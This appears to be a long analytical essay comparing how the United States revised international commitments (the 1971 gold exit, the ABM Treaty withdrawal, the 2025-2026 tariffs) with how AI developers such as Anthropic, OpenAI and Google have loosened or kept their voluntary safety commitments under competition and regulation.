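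Being the only superpower cannot be the whole explanation. By Jervis's account, the United States supported the existing system from the end of the Cold War until the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though it had no equal then either. Jervis also gives weight to the attacks, to Bush's religious outlook and to an American tradition of wanting to reform other countries. With only one superpower to study, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

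A leader can be satisfied with some parts of its own order while revising others. Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019) distinguish the distribution of military power from the rest of the order, such as its rules and institutions, in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?* They call a state reformist if it is content with the distribution of military power but wants to change the rest. Bush's government wanted to preserve American dominance while revising some of the rules. An AI leader that wanted to keep its lead and drop its promises would also be reformist in this sense.

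Steve Chan's *Challenging the liberal order* (2021) compares the United States with China. Chan objects to scholars who decide by definition which states support the order, and wants them to compare what states do. Chan, Weixing Hu and Kai He had earlier proposed standards that include a government's policy statements and its participation in international institutions. The critic in E-International Relations similarly suggests judging the dominant power by comparing its conduct with the order's norms and with its own past behavior.

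Chan concludes that China became less revisionist even as it grew stronger, while the United States became more revisionist, especially during Donald Trump's first term. The United States was losing ground to China in those years, so if anything the comparison links revisionism to decline, and it is not evidence that a growing lead makes a state discard its rules. The result also depends on what counts as the international order, since a state can join many organisations and still ignore their rules.

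### Gold and the import surcharge, 1971

Under the monetary system that the United States and its allies designed at Bretton Woods in 1944, other currencies had fixed values in dollars, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 it did not have enough gold to keep that promise to all of them. Its gold reserves had fallen from more than $24 billion in 1949 to about $10 billion, and foreign governments and central banks held more than three times that amount in dollars.

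On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced, without consulting the allies, that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. He also imposed a 10% surcharge on imports subject to duty. In his televised address he said that the other industrial countries had recovered from the war, so the United States no longer needed to "compete with one hand tied behind her back".

The United States was slipping economically. By World Bank figures, its share of world output fell from about 40% in 1960 to about 35% in 1971, and it was heading for its first annual trade deficit since 1893. In *Influence and Hegemony*, Reich and Lebow (2017) trace the American fears of decline in that decade to the resurgence of Germany and Japan. But both countries still depended on American protection. West Germany had promised in 1967 not to exchange its dollars for gold, largely because it wanted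 American troops to stay.

This dependence helped Nixon get what he wanted. A working party of members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty limiting tariffs, found that the surcharge violated the treaty wherever it raised duties above the maximum rates the United States had accepted. The allies nevertheless agreed in December to raise the value of their currencies, the yen by about 17% against the dollar and the German mark by about 14%. The United States then dropped the surcharge, which had lasted four months, but it never resumed exchanging dollars for gold. Fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1973, and the members of the International Monetary Fund later amended its rules to allow floating rates.

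The two measures are different kinds of evidence. The United States could have delayed or negotiated the end of gold convertibility, but it did not have enough gold to honour the promise in full. Nixon chose to impose the surcharge, breaking a trade rule to change a monetary one, and his partners accepted the change.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each side could so be confident that its missiles would get through, and had less reason to build more. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. He argued that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, and that the two countries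 had signed it "in a vastly different world".

This time the United States was pulling ahead. Russia had inherited the treaty, but its economy was only about 3% the size of America's. The withdrawal was also lawful, since the treaty let a party leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The withdrawal did the United States little immediate harm. President Vladimir Putin called the decision to withdraw a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

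The American withdrawal may have done the United States more harm later. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as Russia's answer to it. Russia might have built them anyway, because its relations with the United States had deteriorated for many other reasons. Still, a government that looked only at the first year or two would have concluded that leaving did almost no harm.

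The American lead had been about as large under President Bill Clinton, who kept the treaty and tried to negotiate changes to it. The United States decided to leave under a new president, soon after the attacks of September 2001. This timing fits the type shift problem, in which new leaders bring new aims, at least as well as it fits Jervis's argument about the superpower's position.

### Tariffs and withdrawals, 2025–2026

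During Trump's second term, the United States revised many of its commitments at once. On 2 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14257, which set a tariff of 10% on most imports and higher rates, up to 50%, on goods from dozens of trading partners. He postponed most of the higher rates a week later and introduced a revised list in August. Duties rose from about 2.4% of the value of American imports in 2024 to around 10% by autumn 2025.

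Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded the GATT in 1995, have promised to keep tariffs below agreed maximums and, with some exceptions, to charge all members the same rate. Setting different rates for different countries is hard to reconcile with that promise. The American government says that its measures concern national security and that the WTO has no power to review them. A final ruling against it is unlikely in any case, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, after the United States spent years blocking the appointment of its judges. A government that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved.

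An American court constrained the president more than the WTO did. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Trump responded with a 10% tariff under a different law, passed in 1974 after Nixon's surcharge, which allows such duties for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

Trump also ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office, and the United States left a year later. In February 2025, he ordered a review of every international organisation the country belonged to, as recounted in a post on *Exit from International Organizations* by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025). A memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 bodies that the United States would leave.

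The number of bodies on the list makes the break look larger than it is. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) points out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of them are on the list. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or programmes. Some, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so no state can withdraw from them. The United States is staying in the World Bank, where it has the most votes, and in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council. It is mostly leaving smaller bodies in which it has less influence.

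By 2024 the United States had lost ground to China but gained on its allies. China's economy grew from a fifth the size of the American one in 2006 to nearly two thirds in 2024, and the American share of the world's military spending fell from 46% to about 37% over the same period. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accepts that the United States had become less dominant over the previous twenty years, but argues that it was still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. The combined economy of the present members of the European Union was slightly larger than the American one in 2008 and about a third smaller in 2024, although part of that change came from a stronger dollar.

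The April order justified the tariffs by citing American decline. It stated that the American share of world manufacturing output had fallen from 28.4% in 2001 to 17.4% in 2023, and that the trade deficit in goods had reached $1.2 trillion. But the countries that accepted the new terms most readily were allies that had become weaker relative to the United States. A leader that wants new rules because it is losing ground to one state may therefore be able to get them from other states that have weakened relative to it.

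### Revision in decline and revision from strength

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that declining states are more likely than others to leave international organisations, and they attribute this to bargaining. A state that expects to get weaker has reason to force a renegotiation early, just as the declining state in Powell's model of war has reason to act early, whereas a rising state can expect better terms if it waits.

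This fits 1971 well and 2025 fairly well. It does not fit the ABM Treaty, which the United States left when its lead over Russia was enormous. Gilpin's comparison of benefits and costs covers all three episodes more easily. In 1971 the existing rules had become a burden to keep, while in 2001 the United States could leave the treaty with little downside.

A decisive lead in AI would resemble the second situation, so the ABM Treaty is the closest of the three precedents. It is also the case in which the United States took the most care to follow the treaty's exit procedure. That may be because the procedure required only a notice, a stated reason and a six-month wait.

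The bargaining account might apply differently to a permanent leader, which would not need to act before its influence faded and could renegotiate whenever it liked. Such a leader might therefore keep an inconvenient agreement longer than a declining power would, but its partners could never count on the agreement lasting.

### Does restraint pay?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has given the best-known reason for a dominant power to keep its own rules. In *After Victory* (2001), he argued that a state that has just won a major war can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting order by accepting limits on its power. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. If it works through institutions that restrain it, they have less to fear, and they cooperate without constant threats or payments. The institutions may also keep serving the leader's interests after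 its power has declined.

By this logic, a stronger leader needs to offer more restraint, because weaker states have more to fear from it. But a leader with a permanent lead would have no decline to prepare for, so it would benefit from restraint mainly by not having to spend resources coercing everyone.

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that the need for legitimacy restrains a dominant state. The state needs legitimacy to use its power effectively, and only others can grant it, so seeking it means giving them some influence. The institutions a dominant state founds also develop their own rules and habits, which it finds difficult to control. Finnemore thinks a superpower can sometimes use hypocrisy to reconcile its ideals with its interests, but that unrestrained hypocrisy destroys its legitimacy. A leader with a bad record may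 therefore have reason to keep professing its old principles, even while it breaks some of them.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) make the main challenge to these arguments in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*. They examined three ways scholars expected acting alone to harm the United States: other states would combine against it, it would lose the benefits of cooperation, and its leadership would lose legitimacy. They concluded that nobody had shown any of these harms to be serious in general. This is a weaker claim than saying that the harms are small, and they accepted that particular policies, such as the invasion of Iraq, could be very harmful.

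They thought an alliance against the United States was very unlikely. The United States is an ocean away from the other major powers, which have more reason to worry about one another. It was already so strong that a great many states would have had to coordinate to match it. All the major powers also had nuclear weapons or could quickly build them, so their survival did not depend on containing the United States.

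Some scholars had replied that states were resisting in subtler ways, which they called soft balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth found that only one of the four main examples, the opposition to the Iraq war, could plausibly count. Even there, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had made clear he would oppose an invasion whether or not the United Nations approved it. Among the other examples, Russia sold nuclear technology to Iran for money, and European governments built up joint forces mainly to deal with crises like those in the Balkans.

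If other states tolerated American dominance partly because their nuclear deterrents kept them safe, an AI lead that threatened those deterrents would remove one of their reasons for tolerating that dominance. They might then resist much harder than they did after 1991, at least while they still could.

On reputation, Brooks and Wohlforth relied on work by George Downs and Michael Jones, who argued that a state has a separate reputation for each agreement or subject. Many scholars had assumed that a state has a single reputation, so that breaking an environmental agreement would also make its trade promises less credible. If Downs and Jones are right, a leading state can drop the commitments it dislikes and still be trusted on the ones it wants to keep.

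Their main point about legitimacy was that breaking an old rule can help to create a new one. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States justified its invasion of Afghanistan by expanding the idea of self-defence to cover attacks on countries harbouring terrorists. It also obtained United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373, which, by their account, endorsed this as a general rule. They added that a leader can limit the damage by consulting allies or doing something useful for them elsewhere. Bush's government often failed to do so. A French diplomat complained that his government had learned of the new American doctrine of preventive war by downloading it from the White House website.

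### What leaving an agreement costs

States leave agreements fairly often. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, and in the last thirty of those years there was about one every ten days. Withdrawal from formal organisations is rarer. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives from 1914 to 2022 and found 387 cases, or three to four a year. States carried out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned.

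A state can sometimes get what it wants by threatening to leave an agreement, without actually leaving. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for countries to deliver one another's mail. He won lower costs for the United States and then cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Also in 2018, he threatened to leave NATO, and other members moved faster towards the 2% of national income they had promised to spend on defence.

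*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that states that leave international organisations look riskier to investors and political analysts afterwards. Other countries also become less likely to sign new treaties with them or elect them to a temporary seat on the Security Council. The material consequences of leaving economic organisations were limited on average. But states probably leave mostly when they expect little harm, so this average may understate the harm of leaving in less favourable circumstances.

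Some evidence now also bears on the dispute over whether states have a single reputation or separate ones. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that withdrawing from a treaty harms later cooperation in security, economics, human rights and the environment. The harm spreads further to other subjects when the withdrawal has larger material consequences. This counts against the idea that a leader can confine the damage to one agreement. Advance warning may not help much. France's allies knew beforehand that it intended to leave an agreement on NATO forces in 1966, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

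In later work, Schmidt found that withdrawal from a treaty speeds up reform of that treaty, because the remaining members have to adapt it, but slows reform of other treaties. A leader that wants to revise one rule may therefore succeed but find the next negotiation harder.

These results are averages across many countries, few of which resemble a superpower. The United States has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it cannot lose an election for a temporary one. A government that distrusts Washington may still sign a treaty with it because it needs the American market or American protection. The studies are stronger evidence that breaking commitments damages trust than that losing trust would restrain a leader that other countries need.

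### How allies have responded since 2025

Most American allies gave way at first. The European Union had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, but it suspended them in the summer of 2025 and accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. Japan accepted the same rate and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Canada retaliated in March but withdrew most of its counter-tariffs in September. NATO's members agreed in June to aim to spend 5% of national income on defence and related items by 2035, though Russia's war in Ukraine was at least as good a reason to do so as American pressure. These governments signed new agreements with a state that had just disregarded earlier ones, as Brooks and Wohlforth would have expected.

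The same governments have also tried to depend less on the United States. The European Union set up a €150 billion loan fund for joint arms purchases, and in January 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded another with India. Canada agreed that month to lower its tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

Allies resisted more firmly when the United States threatened the territory of one of them. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. European leaders refused to negotiate over the island, and the European Parliament suspended work on the trade deal. Trump dropped the tariffs within days. Falling stock and bond prices may have influenced him as much as the allies did, so the episode is only modest evidence that allied opposition can restrain a superpower.

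Few states have copied the American withdrawals, though Argentina announced its own exit from the WHO within weeks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the departure of a powerful state makes others more likely to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed in five years, but such cascades are uncommon. Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* concludes that public support for cooperation largely survives an American exit, and that a withdrawal announcement mainly influences the leader's own supporters.

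Institutions can sometimes do more without a reluctant leader. The WHO's remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had stopped taking part in the talks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that they could have agreed on such a broad and binding text with the Americans at the table. Their 2024 paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, reports that an organisation is more likely to die if a founding member leaves, but that the exit of an economically powerful state can help it survive. Both findings often apply to the United States, which is economically powerful and a founding member of many organisations.

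The departing state may also lose something it valued. A commentary in The Nation (2026) cites the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which supplies market data that American producers use, and an agreement to combat piracy in Asia that spares the American navy some work.

So far, allies have mostly complied while looking for long-term alternatives. New trade routes and arms industries take years to build, so the United States may not feel their full effect until well after the president who prompted them has left office, and an AI actor with a permanent lead might never feel it.

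### Dominance without control

The United States has never been able to arrange the world as it liked. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) tested the main claims of power transition theory against European and world history. They found that no state had been able, for any extended period, to order the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. Reich and Lebow apply this to the United States, whose hegemony they consider a short-lived product of the post-war years, if it existed at all. On their reading, Nixon and his successors were revising an order they only partly controlled.

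Having no equal may even have reduced American influence, according to two arguments that Ikenberry and colleagues summarise. Stephen Walt argues that middle-ranking powers had less reason to defer to the United States once the Soviet threat was gone. Michael Mastanduno argues that Washington could no longer use its allies' need for protection to dictate economic terms, as it had during the Cold War. The concessions of 2025 suggest that this leverage returned as Europe became more afraid of Russia.

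China's response to American tariffs in 2025 showed how far even the strongest state was from a decisive lead. In April the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China imposed high tariffs in return and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. In May the United States cut its rate to 30%, and China lowered its tariffs too. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would not have needed the metals, or could have made China sell them.

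## What AI developers have done with their own safety commitments

No AI developer has led its rivals by much more than a year, so the companies' record mainly shows what happens to voluntary promises in a close race. Anthropic has also published a rule for what it will do if it gets clearly ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels and required stricter safeguards once a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy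 Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

The promise had exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic added a wider exception. It might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

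Anthropic also relaxed some details of its policy. The first version required it to test its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version extended the interval to six months. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated the third level, it decided that this level's security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

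Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some are plausible, since rushed tests are likely to be worse. It also kept the central promise when the third level applied, by building classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But by its own account it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, so the episode shows only that it kept the promise under those conditions.

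On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained the general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an accompanying post. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Claude did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Second, the American government had turned from safety towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

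Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives most weight to rivals. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

That admission matters because a promise to pause is most valuable when a developer has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was tested, so nobody found out whether it would have paused. Anthropic says it considered keeping the promise but defining the later safety levels so loosely that any model would comply, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. An open withdrawal at least lets outsiders see what has changed, but it also shows that a developer can foresee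 that a commitment will become inconvenient and remove it in time to avoid a breach.

### The clause on being in the lead

Anthropic retained some of its promises to delay. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Appendix A lists three competitor-contingent commitments, whose force depends on where Anthropic's rivals stand or what they do.

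| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it promises | Whether it will delay development |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it has matched them |
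| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

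Under the first row of the table, Anthropic should be more careful the further ahead it is, which is the opposite of what people usually worry a leader will do. This is consistent with the case against one company pausing alone, because a company that nobody can overtake gives up little by waiting, and a careless rival will not take its place.

One careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from both promises to delay, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and could not say that all its competitors were careful. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to. Yet it expected this situation when it rewrote the policy.

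The promise in the first row also lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose that Anthropic is nine months ahead and regards a lead of less than three months as insignificant. If a rival keeps working at the same speed while Anthropic waits, the promise runs out after six months, whether or not Anthropic has shown that its model is safe. With a permanent lead, it would never run out. The power shift problem therefore applies here too, because the promise would bind Anthropic longest when its lead is largest, which is also when outsiders would have the least power to enforce it.

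Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgment. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, so a company that wanted to carry on could usually find grounds for thinking that a rival was close. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether an assessment of risk is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals already pose similar risks, they also need the explicit approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body created to represent the company's public mission.

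Little prevents Anthropic from rewriting the clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could in principle delete the clause and train the model on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust anyway.

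Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. At least one revision, in late April, tightened it by letting the Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Staff can also report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see each risk report in full. These arrangements make it harder for the company to drop the clause quietly, but they would do less to stop it from dropping the clause openly, as it did with the original pause.

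### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within weeks, Anthropic reported that AI had begun to accelerate its own research.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and had not observed the required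 acceleration in its current models. One day earlier, in the document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had described that model as below the threshold but called this assessment uncertain.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's unredacted August risk report. METR calculated that the report's figures implied progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, when the threshold was a doubling. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 8 July, a week before that date, Anthropic had changed the definition, specifying that AI-assisted progress would not count if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

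Anthropic thus wrote and revised the threshold, and decided when it had met it. To its credit, it eventually reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company selling shares. But Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The law against misleading investors may have done more than the safety policy to make the decision public. Outsiders also cannot check the decision, because Anthropic withheld its forecasts, saying they could help competitors.

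On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was slowing down unilaterally. According to the essay's passage on the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers that make up the model, harder to steal. Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes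 a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is a later stage than pretraining.

This looks like what the clause on leading would require, but Amodei does not invoke the clause in that passage. He presents the delay as a voluntary decision to meet a higher standard and says no safety incident prompted it. He also describes a race in which the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that believes this can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The announcement of 10 November may have satisfied the clause's other condition, that Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, though the company did not say which future models it meant or when they would arrive. The delay is best read as a use of Anthropic's general freedom to pause, which it had spelled out in the policy in April. It is evidence that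 a company near the front will sometimes slow down without being obliged to, but the clause itself has still not been tested.

Commenters on the post by StanislavKrym disagreed about how much the delay set Anthropic back. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to further sacrifices by the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers are better evidence than the delay because they take longer to reverse and other employees can see them.

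Amodei also wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the 14-day wait would add 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540. The difference roughly measures how much further Anthropic says it would go if its competitors had to do the same.

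A month earlier Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A six-week delay is some evidence against that reading, but Amodei still rejects a general halt. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying it would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

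### OpenAI and Google

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions.

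OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing would greatly help a leader that wanted to slow down, since it would remove a rival when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values and how close that project is to success, and the two would negotiate the details case by case. OpenAI has kept competing while several other developers have declared that AGI is near, and it has not had to break the Charter because the conditions are so open to interpretation.

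OpenAI made another promise that would have mattered only if it got far ahead. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. The cap would have stopped a handful of investors from owning most of the proceeds of AGI.

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control and received a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said in May that the capped structure made sense when it looked as if one project might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong companies. If that was the real reason, suspending the cap would have made more sense than removing it, since a cap of 100 times their investment has no effect until a company has succeeded on an enormous scale.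 The simpler explanation is that investors wanted ordinary shares and OpenAI needed their money.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 exception was much the same. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, although the others would each stay slightly above its level.

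In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it deleted both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

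### The reasons the companies gave

The companies defended almost all these changes by pointing to competition.

| Company | What it changed | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Dropped its pledge on weapons, February 2025 | Global competition for leadership in AI |
| OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards, April 2025 | Another developer might release a dangerous system without them |
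| OpenAI | Removed the cap on profits, October 2025 | Many strong AI companies had emerged |
| Anthropic | Withdrew its general promise to pause, February 2026 | Less careful developers would set the pace |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next model, November 2026 | It wanted a higher standard of safety before training |

None of these developers justified loosening a commitment by saying it was too far ahead to need it. The only measure in the table that tightened a company's conduct came from a developer at or near the front. Taken at face value, the record suggests that close competition leads developers to weaken their commitments and that a comfortable lead might help them keep those commitments.

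There are good reasons to be skeptical when developers say competition made them drop a safety commitment. A company that dropped a promise because nobody could punish it would be unlikely to admit it. Competition is also a convenient excuse, because a company can nearly always name a rival that is close in some way. And leads have been so short that no developer could have cited a decisive lead instead. Since all of these companies faced strong rivals throughout, their record can't be used to separate the effect of competition from that of growing profits, new political leaders or a change of mind.

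If competition was the cause, a developer whose lead grew to two or three years should restore the promises it had given up, starting with those it withdrew because rivals would not match them. If it found new reasons to leave them out, competition was probably not the main reason it dropped them. Anthropic has made this easier to check than other developers have, because it stated in its clause what it would do.

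The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, has compared developers more systematically in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company survey, and eight outside experts graded eight developers in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D in planning for the most extreme risks.

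The three developers with the best grades had the three strongest models, so the leaders were not more careless than the rest. But they were richer than most of the others and had larger safety teams. The grades measure a company's practices at one point in time, so a company could weaken several promises and still come first if its competitors had promised less.

### What the law can enforce

California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes and bars it from making materially false statements about its compliance. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

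SB 53 therefore makes a voluntary promise binding only until the developer amends it. The law might not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy's clause on leading at all, because Anthropic treats that policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the proceeds of Anthropic's share sale, which Ortutay puts at $81 billion.

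The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $30 billion for a company with sales of $1 trillion. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but only if the model is on the European market. It therefore has much less power over a developer that keeps its best system for its own research. Amodei's proposals would partly close this gap by requiring risk assessments for training runs inside the company.

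People harmed by an AI system can also sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with a new federal law should not shield a company from such claims. Both think liability is necessary but insufficient. Courts can award damages only after harm has occurred, so liability would not help if the harm were one company becoming too powerful to sue.

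State officials have already stopped one developer from dropping a commitment. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge this because they protect the assets of charities in their states. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it accepted further conditions on safety before they let the reorganisation go ahead. OpenAI kept the promises that these officials could defend under charity law, but it still removed its profit cap.

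The federal government has acted faster and with less explanation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

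Anthropic's lead did not protect it and may have attracted the government's attention. This is the strongest evidence that a leading developer is still far from a decisive strategic advantage, at least over the state where it operates. But the government was pursuing its own security policy, not enforcing Anthropic's promises. A state with this much power over a developer can also press it to abandon its promises.

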